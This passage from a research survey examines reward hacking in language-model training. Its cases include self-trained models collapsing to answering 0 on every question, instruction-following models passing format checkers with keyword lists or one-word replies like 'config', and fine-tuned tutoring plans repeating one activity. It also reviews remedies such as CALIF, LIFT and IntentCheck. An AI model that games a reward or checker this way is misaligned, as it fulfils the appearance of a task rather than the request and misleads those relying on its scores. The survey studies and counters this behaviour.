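Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, observed a collapse. When they trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions with majority votes, it improved for a while and then collapsed after 500 steps. They give two rollouts from step 846:

- One question asked how to prepare a sugar solution with 100 g of water. The model correctly calculated that it needed 68.4 g of sucrose.
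- The other asked for the maximum speed of a wheel driven by a torque τ₀ against friction that grows with speed. The model correctly derived τ₀/k, where k is the friction coefficient.

In both cases, the model then gave 0 as its final answer. Every other rollout did the same, so the reward was 1. A year earlier, *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) had reported initial gains followed by collapse.

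The model kept its reasoning and changed only the last few characters of its output, which incurred very little penalty. Suppose the original model would have answered 0 with a probability of one in a million. Always answering 0 then adds about ln(1,000,000) = 13.8 to the KL divergence. Rahman and colleagues used a penalty weight of 0.001, so this would lower the reward by about 0.014, while going from 62.5% agreement to full agreement raises the average reward by 0.375. The comparison is rough, because GRPO rescales the rewards and averages over the length of the output, but the penalty was clearly too small to prevent the shortcut.

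Majority voting worked only for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had trained on an additional trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of mathematical text. That model improved on both mathematics and science. Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse at mathematics even as its training reward rose. Rahman and colleagues also tried rewarding the model's confidence in its own words, which led to collapse in every setting.

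They attribute the difference to pretraining and to how faithful the model's reasoning is, meaning whether it supports the final answer. In a separate experiment with correct labels for only eight mathematics questions, Llama came close to its maximum reward after 55 training steps, while Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 302. They used a language model to judge the rollouts, and it rated Llama's reasoning as supporting its correct answers much less often, which suggests that Llama was memorizing them.

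To test this explanation, Rahman and colleagues fine-tuned copies of the base version of Llama-3.2-3B on 43,500 mathematics problems before reinforcement learning, some with full reasoning and others with only the final solutions. Under majority voting, only the copies trained on full reasoning improved substantially, and the best of them had also trained on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. The results are stronger evidence that this training helps than that the explanation is correct. Fine-tuning on full reasoning made the model more faithful, but it also supplied almost four times as much text as fine-tuning on final solutions, and each faithfulness measurement covered only eight questions.

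Another of their experiments suggests that wrong labels are not enough to cause a collapse. They fixed the labels in advance, so the labels couldn't change if the model drifted towards answering 0, and replaced some of them with the model's most common wrong answer. The Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% of the labels wrong, while Llama got worse once half were wrong.

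### Why wrong votes often cancel out

The account based on single questions has trouble explaining some of the successes. TTRL raised the majority-vote accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, from 66.4% to 85.2%. If each question could only reinforce its own leading answer, the vote's accuracy could not have risen. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) explains the gain by considering the whole batch of questions behind each update.

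Each training step adds up the gradients from all questions in the batch and updates the model's shared parameters once. In the reported measurements, a question's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. A wrong vote on one question therefore matters little by itself. Many wrong votes do harm if they push the parameters in a common direction, but largely cancel out if they push in unrelated directions.

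Wilson and colleagues express this as a formula. Let B be the number of questions in a batch and ε the share with a wrong vote. Let R be the size of the misdirected part of the update, relative to the update from correct labels. Then

R² = ε · (s_e² / s_g²) · (1 + (εB − 1)ρ_e) / (1 + (B − 1)ρ_g),

where s_e and s_g are the typical sizes of the errors and of the correct gradients, and ρ_e and ρ_g measure how well each set is aligned from question to question. For an invented case, take 30% wrong votes, errors as large as the correct gradients, and ρ_g = 0.02. The misdirected part R is then:

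| Questions per batch | Unrelated errors (ρ_e = 0) | Errors with a shared direction (ρ_e = 0.02) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 256 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| 4,096 | 0.06 | 0.30 |

Larger batches remove unrelated errors, but shared errors never fall below 0.30 in this example.

Wilson and colleagues tested which case applies by scoring the same rollouts with votes and with correct answers and comparing the resulting gradients. For Qwen3-4B-Base, on questions where the vote was usually right, the average alignment was 0.022 between correct gradients and 0.0004 between the errors, about the same as for a random reward. After correcting for the noise from sampling questions, the updates from votes and from correct answers pointed in the same direction, within the margin of error, for all five models tested. In the first training batch, 76 of 256 questions had a wrong majority answer, but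 the update from the whole batch still raised the expected accuracy on 82% of those questions.

Wilson and colleagues also tested whether the pattern of reward errors matters apart from their number. When they reversed a random 20% of the correct rewards, the expected update kept its direction. They then reversed the same share by a rule, marking the longest correct answers as wrong and the shortest incorrect ones as right. The cosine between that update and the correct one fell to 0.29 (identical directions have a cosine of 1). When they reversed 30% by the same rule, the cosine was −0.13, so the update pointed slightly away from the correct one.

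Training on votes and training on correct labels gave different results, even though the votes moved the model in the correct direction at each step. After 20 steps, the accuracy of a single answer on MATH-500 had risen by 23.7 percentage points with votes and 26.2 with correct labels. The accuracy of a 64-answer vote rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with votes, but to 84.5% with correct labels. Training on votes mostly helped the model give its leading answer more reliably, though it also corrected some leading answers. Of the 66 hardest-level problems with a wrong majority answer at the start, 13 had a correct one by step 20, about three times as many as chance variation between samples would produce.

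### Short runs and long runs

The evidence for cancellation comes from early training on varied questions. Wilson and colleagues trained for 20 steps on 5,120 questions from a collection of about 29,000, so the model had little chance to see any question more than once. Rahman and colleagues used 1,024 questions in batches of 64, so the model had seen each one about 31 times by step 500. The AIME run repeated just 30 problems. Repetition brings training closer to the collapse proposition, in which the same vote keeps reinforcing the same answer.

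Wilson and colleagues expect self-generated labels to fail when the same questions recur often enough for their errors to accumulate, or when many questions share a misconception. They saw early signs of accumulation in their own run. Over nine steps, the errors added up slightly faster than they would have in random directions, but much more slowly than the correct gradients. After step 15, the model's outputs became much more random, and the researchers did not analyse the run beyond that point.

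Answering 0 to everything is an extreme case of a shared error, because a single change to the model produces that answer on every question. The cancellation result therefore does not apply to a model that has begun to collapse. It also doesn't show when a collapse will begin, since the researchers trained only one model, briefly. Rahman and colleagues' results are better evidence on long training runs, but they cover only small models, with up to 8 billion parameters.

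### Penalties, reasoning paths and fixed targets

The simplest remedy is to give less weight to questions on which the rollouts already agree. Yang and colleagues reduce the weight when the number of different answers is at most a tenth of the number of rollouts, or three or fewer for 32 rollouts. In a batch of two questions, one with 2 different answers and the other with 10, the first would get a weight of only about 0.0003. This penalty slows the final approach to unanimity, but it also discards easy questions that the model answers correctly. Once all rollouts agree, the penalty has no effect because the advantages are already zero.

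Zhang and colleagues' remedy, CoVo, rewards rollouts whose reasoning has high consistency and low volatility. It divides each rollout into steps and, at each step, measures the probability the model assigns to every final answer that appeared in the group. A rollout's consistency is the share of steps at which its own answer is the most probable. Its volatility is the position of the last step at which some other answer was more probable, as a fraction of the total number of steps. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, correct rollouts had an average consistency of 0.82 and incorrect ones 0.24.

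If some rollouts for the sugar problem end with 68.4 and others switch to 0 at the end, the ones that switch would score poorly, because the calculation should make 68.4 the more probable answer well before then. The switch is no longer penalized when every rollout ends with 0, because there is no other answer to compare and every step counts as consistent. To keep the answers varied, CoVo adds a reward for less predictable reasoning.

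A third remedy fixes the target before reinforcement learning begins. *Learning via Self-Consistency for Diffusion-based Video Reasoning* (Ni, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a model that answers questions by generating video. In one task, the model has to paint a described object red, such as the luggage in front of a particular person. A program then extracts the red area as a mask. The consensus mask contains the pixels that the model painted in at least nine of ten videos.

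If the reward were agreement among the model's current outputs, the model could learn to output only empty masks, which agree perfectly. Ni and colleagues name this risk but do not report a run in which it happened. They compute the consensus mask once for each image and reward overlap with it throughout training, so an empty mask earns nothing unless the consensus mask is also empty. Likewise, a language model that always answered 0 would be rewarded only on questions whose stored label was 0.

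The measures in the results table differ from row to row, so each remedy can only be compared with the other figures in its own row.

| Remedy and test | Without the remedy | With the remedy | With correct labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diversity penalty with confidence-weighted votes, Qwen2.5-7B, average of three mathematics tests | 51.6% (majority vote) | 53.8% | 78.7% |
| Path-level consistency, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on MATH-500 | 67.8% (majority vote) | 68.2% | 67.6% |
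| Fixed consensus, video model solving mazes | 66.1% (before reinforcement learning) | 95.6% | 98.9% |

Path-level consistency and majority voting reached nearly the same final accuracy. The stronger evidence for path-level consistency is that its rewards stayed accurate during training, while those from majority voting became less accurate. The fixed consensus produced a large gain, but Ni and colleagues did not compare it with a consensus that changes during training, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from keeping the consensus fixed.

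However, Wilson and colleagues found that fixed targets from a frozen copy of the original model were nearly as accurate as current votes but delivered far less of the correct update. Ni and colleagues partly avoid this problem by renewing the targets once. The original model supplies the targets for supervised fine-tuning, and the fine-tuned model then supplies them for reinforcement learning.

Fixing the target does not correct mistakes that all the rollouts share. In most of the remaining maze failures, all four test videos entered the same hole. The problem was more common in the painting task, where even a pixel that all ten videos painted belonged to the described object only 64.6% of the time.

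## Format constraints: language models that satisfy the checker and skip the request

People often add rules to their requests to language models, such as a word limit, a keyword or a layout. A short program can check many of these rules, so researchers use such programs to compare models and to provide rewards in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The constraint is that the answer obeys every rule, and the intent is that it also does what the user asked. Because a format check tests only the rules, a model can pass by writing a few words that break none of them but don't answer the request.

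### Checks on instructions

IFEval, a benchmark from 2023, contains 25 templates for such rules. By 2025, many leading models scored above 80% on it, including some with only 2 billion parameters. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, showed that most of these models had overfitted to the 25 templates. They wrote 58 new rules, attached them to real chatbot requests and called the resulting set of 300 prompts IFBench. The rules include the following:

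- Include exactly N numbers.
- End every sentence with an emoji.
- Do not repeat any word more than N times.
- Start each word with the next letter of the alphabet.

Each rule comes with a Python function that returns pass or fail. For the first rule, the function only has to count the numbers in the answer, so the result doesn't depend on the request.

Very short answers are also more likely to pass under many of these rules. If a model ends 95% of its sentences with the required emoji, a ten-sentence answer passes about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), while a one-sentence answer passes 95%.

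For training, Pyatkin and colleagues wrote 29 more rules, called IFTrain, and combined them with those from IFEval. They attached up to six rules to each request and trained models with GRPO, the algorithm from the previous sections, using a reward based on the number of rules an answer satisfies.

### Keyword lists and placeholder titles

The training improved the models' benchmark scores but made them worse at answering requests. In one example, the request was a mathematics problem about the best price for potted flowers. The rules required at least 972 words, at least six highlighted sections, four keywords and five uses of the word "interview". The trained model's answer kept repeating the required words in bold and never mentioned flowers.

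Pyatkin and colleagues proposed adding a preference reward to the checker's reward, V. A reward model trained to predict which answers people prefer scores each answer that satisfies at least one rule. The total reward for that answer is V + 1 if the score is above 7 and V − 0.5 otherwise. They tested both rewards on Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters. AlpacaEval 2, in the last column, compares a model's answers to ordinary requests with those of GPT-4 Turbo.

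| Training | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before reinforcement learning | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Checker reward only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Checker and preference rewards | 86.1 | 30.0 | 31.6 |

The preference reward restored most of the lost quality but erased about three quarters of the gain on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues call the loss in instruction following slight, which fits the IFEval score better than the IFBench score.

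The combined reward can still favor the shortcut. With a single rule, a list of keywords that passes the checker scores 0.5, a good answer that passes scores 2, and any answer that fails scores 0. A good answer that passes with probability p scores 2p on average, so the keyword list is the better choice when p is below 25%. With the checker alone, the list would be better whenever p is below 100%.

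The problem was known before IFBench. *IFDECORATOR* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) credits the first study of it to *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on the same open model. The model's developers stopped training when its general abilities began to decline. Guo and colleagues describe a prompt that asks for a blog title in double angle brackets, where a model can pass the check by returning the word "title" in brackets. They also observed lists with dummy entries, single letters repeated to reach a required count, and section markers copied without content.

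Their remedy, IntentCheck, uses a language model to judge whether the answer fulfils the purpose of the request. An answer earns a reward of 1 only if it passes both this check and the rules, so a keyword list earns nothing unless the language model wrongly accepts it. To measure shortcuts separately, they wrote trap instructions that invite them and kept these out of the training reward. IntentCheck reduced the share of traps on which the model took the shortcut from 14.53% to 7.60%. When scripts alone determined the reward, the share peaked at about 66%. A model trained without IntentCheck nevertheless scored 90.0% on IFEval.

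### Five numbers and no explanation

In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) found the same behaviour in current commercial and open models. They measured constraint satisfaction with IFBench's checkers and had three language models rate how well each answer served the request, from 1 to 10. DeepSeek V4 Pro's explanation averaged 9.33 when the prompt contained only the request. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, the model replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4", which passed the checker but scored 2.00 for quality.

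Every model in this comparison answered well without the added constraints and worse with them. The models that satisfied the constraints most often declined the most. This matters for public rankings because Artificial Analysis, a widely used evaluation platform, measures instruction following only by constraint satisfaction on IFBench.

The comparison does not show that training on checkers caused the decline, since the models differ in many other ways. The OLMo 3 family provides more direct evidence because its developers released versions from before and after RLVR. In all three pairs, constraint satisfaction was higher and quality lower after RLVR, although that training also included other tasks.

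Yoon and colleagues then ran the training themselves, using about 95,000 prompts with one to five rules each. The reward was the share of rules the model satisfied. The five settings were two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, each with and without a reasoning stage before the answer, and Tülu 3. On average, constraint satisfaction rose from 26.98% to 44.93%, while quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96.

Quality fell by an average of 1.26 points even where the original model had already passed the rules. It fell by 2.05 points where the original model had failed and the trained model passed, though some of that loss might be due to the difficulty of obeying the rules. In one case where the original model had passed, the request was to explain a piece of code without using any word more than five times. The original model gave a short, accurate explanation, while the trained model answered "config".

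### The term missing from the reward

Yoon and colleagues use Bayes' rule, a basic identity of probability theory, to identify what the reward leaves out. Let x be the request, c the rules and y the answer. The probability of an answer given both the request and the rules is

p(y | x, c) = p(c | y, x) · p(y | x) / p(c | x).

The denominator is the same for every answer, so the best answer maximizes

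log p(c | y, x) + log p(y | x).

The first term is high when the answer obeys the rules, and the checker substitutes for it. The second is high when the answer would be a likely response to the request without the rules, and the checker reward has no equivalent of it. "Config" scores well on the first term but is a very unlikely response to a request for an explanation.

In the general form B + λV, the second term belongs to the base objective B. In this training, B contains only a KL penalty for departing from the original model, with a weight of just 0.001. Raising the weight does not solve the problem, because it also penalizes the changes needed to obey the rules. With the smallest Qwen3 model, a weight of 0.05 kept quality at its original 3.98, but constraint satisfaction rose only from 22.22% to 23.00%. Guo and colleagues also found that a KL penalty did not prevent shortcuts.

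To estimate the missing term, Yoon and colleagues use the original model. They give it the request without the rules and compute the average log-probability it assigns to each token of the answer:

ℓ(y; x) = (1/n) Σ log π(yₜ | x, earlier tokens),

where n is the number of tokens and π is the original model's probability. For the smallest Qwen3 model without reasoning, this average was −1.50 before training, equivalent to a typical token probability of 22%. After training on the checker alone, it was −5.91, or 0.3%. The drop is consistent with the diagnosis.

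### Rewarding likelihood leads to repetition

Yoon and colleagues tried to fix this by adding the missing term to the reward, as a bonus of 0.1 × exp(ℓ) for answers that satisfied at least one rule. Quality fell to 1.91, even lower than the 2.16 the same model reached with the checker alone. The average answer grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens and became repetitive, with the share of distinct two-token sequences falling from 71% to 18%.

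Repetition raises the average because a language model assigns high probability to repeated text. Take an answer of 200 tokens with an average log-probability of −1.5, for a total of −300. If the model then repeats a phrase for 800 tokens, each with a log-probability of −0.05, the total falls to −340, but the average over all 1,000 tokens rises to −0.34. The bonus more than triples, from 0.022 to 0.071. If the bonus used the total instead, a one-word answer would usually score best, because every added token lowers the total.

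Once the model usually passes, a difference of 0.05 in the bonus can determine the direction of training, even though passing earns a reward of 1. This is because GRPO rescales the rewards within each group, as it did with the partial credit for Dafny programs.

The bonus was meant to make answers depend on the request again, but likelihood is only a proxy for a good answer. Maximizing it led the model to a second shortcut, writing long, repetitive answers instead of very short ones.

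### CALIF: a range instead of a maximum

Yoon and colleagues' own method, CALIF (Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following), rewards likelihood only within a range. Before training, the original model answers each prompt twice, once with the rules and once without. The method then computes how likely each answer is given the request alone. The answer written with the rules sets the lower bound, ℓ₀, and the answer written without them sets the upper bound, ℓ₁.

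The table shows the reward for an answer that passes a single rule, assuming a bonus of 0.1 and invented bounds of −1.8 and −1.2. An answer that fails the rule earns 0 in every region.

| Average log-probability | Typical answer | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below −1.8 | A bare keyword or a list of numbers | 1 |
| From −1.8 to −1.2 | A full answer that obeys the rule | 1.1 |
| Above −1.2 | Repetitive, highly predictable text | 0 |

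If the original model's two answers put the bounds in the wrong order, there is no bonus, but answers above ℓ₁ still earn nothing.

Across the five settings, CALIF raised constraint satisfaction from 26.98% to 34.64% and left quality at 4.59, slightly above the original 4.51. Where the original model had failed the rules and the trained one passed, quality fell by only 0.28 points. The results for the smallest Qwen3 model without reasoning show what each bound contributes:

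| Training | Constraint satisfaction | Quality | Average log-probability | Tokens per answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 22.22% | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| Checker only | 41.44% | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
| CALIF without the lower bound | 43.00% | 2.16 | −6.83 | 106 |
| CALIF without the upper bound | 30.67% | 3.51 | −1.21 | 780 |
| CALIF | 28.78% | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |

Without the lower bound, very short answers also receive the bonus, and the result is much the same as with the checker alone. Without the upper bound, answers grow longer and quality declines, though less than under the direct likelihood reward.

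Under CALIF, the shortcut can still get more reward than a full answer. A bare keyword that always passes gets 1, while a full answer that passes with probability p gets 1.1p on average, so the keyword has the higher expected reward whenever p is below 91%. The method probably works because the original model mostly writes full answers, and the bonus then favours the full answers among those that pass. Quality stayed near the original level for every bonus from 0.001 to 1.0, which fits with GRPO's rescaling of small differences.

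The method improves constraint satisfaction much less than the checker alone, by an average of 7.66 percentage points compared with 17.95. Part of the difference comes from nearly empty answers that passed the checker, and losing those does no harm. But some rules, such as starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet, force a good answer away from ordinary wording. The original model often breaks such a rule, so its answer can set a lower bound that no answer following the rule reaches, and answers that follow the rule would then get no bonus.

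On three other benchmarks, whose lists of criteria cover both the rules and the request, CALIF improved on the original models in 40 of 45 comparisons, while training on the checker alone improved on them in 14. Training on the checker alone beat CALIF in only four comparisons, all on a measure of format.

### LIFT: requirements on content

CALIF infers the request's influence from likelihood. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026), a study from AI21 Labs, instead turns the request into further requirements that an answer must meet.

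Qwen2.5-7B was first trained on IFTrain to observe how a model satisfies the checker while skipping the request. The median answer on held-out prompts shrank from 114 words to 28.5 after 180 steps and to 18 after 390. By then, 38% of answers scored at least 0.8 out of 1 with fewer than 30 words. One prompt asked for a chapter of an alternate history of the Chinese revolution of 1911–1912, with no word used more than four times. The model answered "China" and received a full score.

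Their own training set, LIFT-Train, asks for documents on given topics, most of them with an outline. Each rule is scoped, meaning that it applies to one section. In an example about the Ice Hockey World Championships, the section on history has four requirements:

- Explain the significance of the championships.
- Describe their origins.
- Use the word "tournament" at least three times.
- Write in German.

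Programs check the last two, and a language model judges the first two from the text of that section alone. Following the outline counts for 10% of the reward, and the average over all other requirements counts for 90%.

On this training set, the median answer length stayed between 389 and 533.5 words, and no high-scoring answer had fewer than 30. Goldstein and colleagues say that a document without meaningful content scores close to zero, but their formula allows a higher score. If every section had the four requirements above, a few empty German sentences containing "tournament" could satisfy half of them, and with the right headings the document would earn 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. A full document would earn 1, so the model still gains by adding the content. The trained model averaged 0.82 on the matching benchmark.

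Scoping prevents a single passage from satisfying the requirements for the whole document, but it was probably not what kept the answers long. Goldstein and colleagues also trained on a version without outlines, in which every requirement applied to the whole answer. Those answers stayed long too, so the researchers attribute the length to the requirements on content. The comparison with IFTrain is not exact, because the topics also differed.

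The table gives scores for Qwen2.5-7B after 180 steps. Yoon and colleagues used benchmarks with lists of criteria, including AdvancedIF and ComplexBench.

| Benchmark | Before training | Trained on IFTrain | Trained on LIFT-Train |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IFEval | 0.712 | 0.764 | 0.723 |
| IFBench | 0.270 | 0.430 | 0.278 |
| LIFT's own benchmark | 0.423 | 0.451 | 0.822 |
| AdvancedIF | 0.392 | 0.374 | 0.401 |
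| ComplexBench | 0.324 | 0.316 | 0.327 |

Training on LIFT avoided the collapse but barely improved the model on IFBench. The gains on the two outside benchmarks were also under one percentage point, so the case for LIFT depends more on the quality of the trained model's answers than on better instruction following elsewhere.

### When a stricter format is enough

Some format rewards apply to the model's reasoning rather than to a user's rules. Developers often require the model to put its reasoning and its answer between separate pairs of tags, so that a program can find the answer. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-Zero*, compared two versions of this reward on a model with 104 billion parameters:

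- The loose version required tags only around the reasoning.
- The strict version also required tags around the answer, and the output had to end immediately after the closing tag.

Under the loose check, outputs grew rapidly while the reward stayed flat. The model was adding endless garbled text after its answer. The check did not penalize this text, and the training method may have encouraged it, since the early training stage gives more weight to longer correct outputs. The strict check prevented the problem, and Tang and colleagues used it throughout their training.

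A tighter checker was enough here because the missing requirement, stopping after the answer, was a matter of format, and a separate reward covered correctness. A vacuous program specification can similarly be strengthened by adding the missing condition. But counting words or tags can't establish that a model has written a history chapter.

*Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (2025) reports a similar problem with medical questions, where models answered directly or broke the required structure. A reward that penalized both failures made them less common in two 3-billion-parameter models, and accuracy stayed good.

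### Model judges of quality

Most of the evidence that answers got worse comes from language model judges. Yoon and colleagues took their scoring instructions from Pyatkin and colleagues. The judge rates the answer's helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth and creativity as a response to the request without the added rules.

Scoring answers against the original request can penalize correct behaviour. One IFBench rule tells the model to output only a given sentence and ignore all other requests, so an answer that obeys it must score badly. Shorter answers can also be better. *SciIF* (2026), a study of scientific instructions, found that training on checkers removed introductions and commentary that broke strict formats. The training's gains on IFEval were concentrated in rules that penalize such extra text.

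The main result holds despite these objections. Quality also fell where both the original and the trained model had obeyed the same rules, and "config" is a poor explanation by any standard. The judges did not simply prefer long answers, since the method that produced repetitive answers of 1,677 tokens scored lowest of all those tested on that model. In a separate test, a judge compared answers from CALIF and from checker-only training in both orders. It preferred CALIF's in 1,065 of 1,500 cases and the other model's in 222, and the rest counted as ties.

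The judges are less reliable at recognizing when an answer fails a specific requirement. Goldstein and colleagues compared their judge, Gemma-4-31B, with human labels on 305 answers, 78 of which people had rejected. When the judge read the whole document, it caught only 10 of these. When it read only the relevant section, it caught 33 but still accepted the other 45. A model under training could learn to exploit those errors, although the LIFT runs showed no sign of this.

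CALIF uses a judge for evaluation but not for training. Yoon and colleagues compared it with rewards that gave the same bonus for a high judge score. On the larger Qwen3 model with reasoning, rewards from a stronger judge model led to higher quality than CALIF (5.32 against 4.95) but lower constraint satisfaction (41.00% against 43.33%). The judge-based reward had an advantage on quality because training and evaluation used the same scoring instructions.

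A model rewarded only for quality can fail in the opposite way, by neglecting the rules. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) reports that training on a learned reward model lowered IFBench scores from 29.22 to 26.89 for Qwen3-4B and from 53.00 to 40.11 for GLM-4.7-Flash. Qwen3-4B's score rose to 32.88 when a language model judged its answers instead, and to 33.11 with a judge that followed a list of criteria.

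## Predicting which shortcut a model will learn

Researchers have usually explained shortcuts after seeing them. The calculation of checkerboard stiffness, for example, explained a pattern designers already knew, and the analysis of critical pixels included pictures of one-pixel links. A mechanistic diagnosis would be more useful if it identified the shortcut before training, while the designer could still change the checker.

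A prediction about which shortcut a model will learn counts as a success only if it is specific, researchers commit to it before they see how the trained model behaves, and the experiment could plausibly have come out differently. "The model will answer 0 to every question" is specific, but "the model will exploit the reward" is too vague because almost any flaw would confirm it. The last condition rules out experiments that build the expected result into the training data.

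Diagnosing a shortcut can let researchers predict which change will remove it, even if nobody predicted the shortcut itself. Predicting when a shortcut will take over during training is a separate problem.

### The highest score on a tutoring metric

The most direct way to predict a shortcut is to work out which output would get the highest score. Weimer's advice to check whether an empty program could pass a test is a simple version of this. *The learner who does not learn* (Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz, 2026) does the same for a metric of teaching quality.

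In their study, a language model reads a short description of a learner and plans five activities. For each activity it makes five decisions, such as how much support to give and what kind of task to set, and each decision has four options. Tables based on theories of learning score every choice from −1 to +1 according to how well it suits the learner's situation. The metric is the average of the 25 scores:

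score = (1/25) Σₜ Σⱼ sⱼ(xₜⱼ, c),

where xₜⱼ is the option chosen for decision j in activity t, c is the learner's situation and sⱼ is the score from the tables.

The situation c stays the same throughout the plan, and no term compares one activity with another. The best choices for the first activity are therefore the best for all five, so the highest-scoring plan repeats them five times. Suppose the options for one decision score 0.6, 0.4, 0.1 and −0.3. A varied plan that uses the first two options twice each and the third once averages 0.42, while repeating the first option averages 0.6. More accurate tables might change which activity the highest-scoring plan repeats, but it would still repeat one activity.

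Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on 589 cases to raise this score. The resulting model repeated its choices across all five activities in every case, including 200 cases not used in training. Before fine-tuning, the model had produced no fully repetitive plans on the training cases.

The researchers also had 31 trained educators rate plans for 30 cases where the score had been especially low, without telling them which plans had changed. The score rose from +0.05 to +0.42, but the average rating fell from 4.46 to 3.03 out of 5. Ratings of eight unchanged plans stayed about the same. Repetition probably explains only part of the fall, because the fine-tuned model also copied nearly all its activity descriptions from a bank of 100 stock phrases. But the educators noticed the repetition. When asked about the weakest aspect of each plan, they complained about repetition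 in 19–25% of comments on the new plans and at most 3% of comments on the other plans, according to two coders.

The exact match between the predicted optimum and the model's behaviour is weaker evidence than it appears. The training examples were themselves the highest-scoring plans, all of them repetitive, so the model only had to imitate them and the prediction was almost certain to hold. Reinforcement learning with the metric as the reward would be a better test, because the model would have to find the repetitive plan itself. It might settle on something else, much as the robot that flipped a brick may have missed a higher reward for stacking it upside down.

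The analysis of the optimum also didn't predict that the model would fail on one of the five decisions, the type of cognitive task, because the formula treats all five alike. After fine-tuning, the model prescribed "iterative practice" to all 200 new learners. Its score for that decision fell from 0.24 to 0.04, but gains on the other four hid the loss.

Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz found a possible reason. The tables score the type of task partly by the learner's stage of progress, which neither the language models nor a simple word-based classifier could reliably identify from the descriptions. They ranked the five decisions by how well the original models could identify the relevant facts about the learner, and this ranking closely matched the number of different options the fine-tuned model still used (a correlation of 0.95). This explanation is a hypothesis for another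 study to test, because it rests on only five decisions and was devised after the result.

Knowing the optimum did not immediately lead to a better metric either. The researchers rescored the plans, assuming that the learner progresses from one activity to the next. Full repetition was then optimal in only 45 of 432 possible situations, but the fine-tuned plans still scored 0.07 higher than the originals.

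### Graph connectivity and the length of paths

In the tutoring study, the shortcut followed from the scoring formula alone. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, studied a shortcut that also depends on the network's depth and its training data. They trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on graphs, sets of nodes with links between some of them. The network had to predict whether a path joins each pair of nodes, so connectivity was its task rather than a penalty on its output.

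Two-layer transformers trained on random 20-node graphs were almost perfect on new graphs of the same kind. They failed on nearly every graph made of two separate ten-node chains or two separate ten-node cliques (groups in which every node links to every other).

Ye and colleagues trace these failures to a heuristic based on degree, the number of links a node has. In a random graph, two nodes with many links usually belong to the same large component, so guessing that a path joins them tends to work. In the graph with two cliques, every node has nine links, but no path leads from one clique to the other.

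The networks were deep enough to do better. Let A be a matrix with a 1 for each pair of linked nodes and a 1 for each node paired with itself. An entry of Aᵏ is positive exactly when a path of at most k links joins the two nodes. In the simplified transformer that Ye and colleagues analyse, each layer can multiply three copies of its input, so it can turn Aᵏ into A³ᵏ. Each added layer triples the distance the network can cover, from 3 links with one layer to 9 with two and 27 with three.

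They proved that a network with L layers can solve every graph with a diameter of at most 3ᴸ, where the diameter is the longest distance between any two connected nodes. They also proved that the network must fail on some graph with a diameter of 3ᴸ + 1 if its weights are not negative. A chain of ten nodes has a diameter of 9, which is the limit for two layers.

The model learned the heuristic because some of the training graphs exceeded the limit. If relabelling the nodes makes no difference to a layer, its weights divide into two parts. One part passes information along links, which is the general method, and the other adds up information from the whole graph, which amounts to counting degrees. In a two-layer network, the link-passing part contributes nothing to the score of two connected nodes that are more than 9 links apart, so only the degree-counting part can raise it.

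The loss function in the analysis makes such pairs influential. In its simplest form, it converts a score z into a probability of 1 − e⁻ᶻ that a path exists. Each unconnected pair pushes its score down with a force of 1, while a connected pair pulls its score up with a force of

1/(1 − e⁻ᶻ) − 1.

At z = 0.01 this is 99.5, so one missed connected pair pulls about as hard as 100 unconnected pairs push. The pull weakens as the score rises, and the effect on the weights depends on the nodes' degrees. But if every training graph is within the limit, the general method can cover all connected pairs, and the unconnected pairs can drive the degree part to zero.

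Ye and colleagues therefore predicted that the same two-layer transformer would learn the general method if they removed every training graph with a diameter above 9. The network trained on the remaining graphs generalized to the two chains, while the one trained on all graphs did not. The restriction also helped with the cliques.

A closer test used a one-layer network, whose limit is 3, and found that the best cutoff for the diameter of training graphs was the limit itself. When no training graph had a diameter above 3, the general method's share of the weights (measured by their squared size) rose to nearly 100%. Allowing diameters of up to 4 made the network perform poorly on chains. With a cutoff of 2, the network learned to handle paths of that length but not longer ones.

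The prediction was specific and could have failed, since training on a narrower set of graphs might easily have made the network generalize worse. However, it concerned the remedy, and Ye and colleagues had already seen the failure on chains and cliques before they developed the theory.

The theory also does not give the share of long-path graphs at which the heuristic takes over. In the experiments, a small share did no harm, and the one-layer network still solved the chains as long as the general method made up roughly 90% of its weights. The distance limit still held well without the assumption of non-negative weights. Simplified two-layer networks were at least 99% accurate for nodes up to 9 links apart, and three-layer networks for nodes up to 27 links apart. Both were unreliable beyond those distances.

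### A successful repair and an easy test

Rabby and Auer (2026) also predicted a remedy in *When Graph-JEPA Learns the Wrong Thing*, and the result was more dramatic but harder to interpret. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) hides part of its input and predicts a numerical representation of the hidden part from the rest. A slowly updated copy of the same network produces the target representation. The constraint is that the prediction must match this target.

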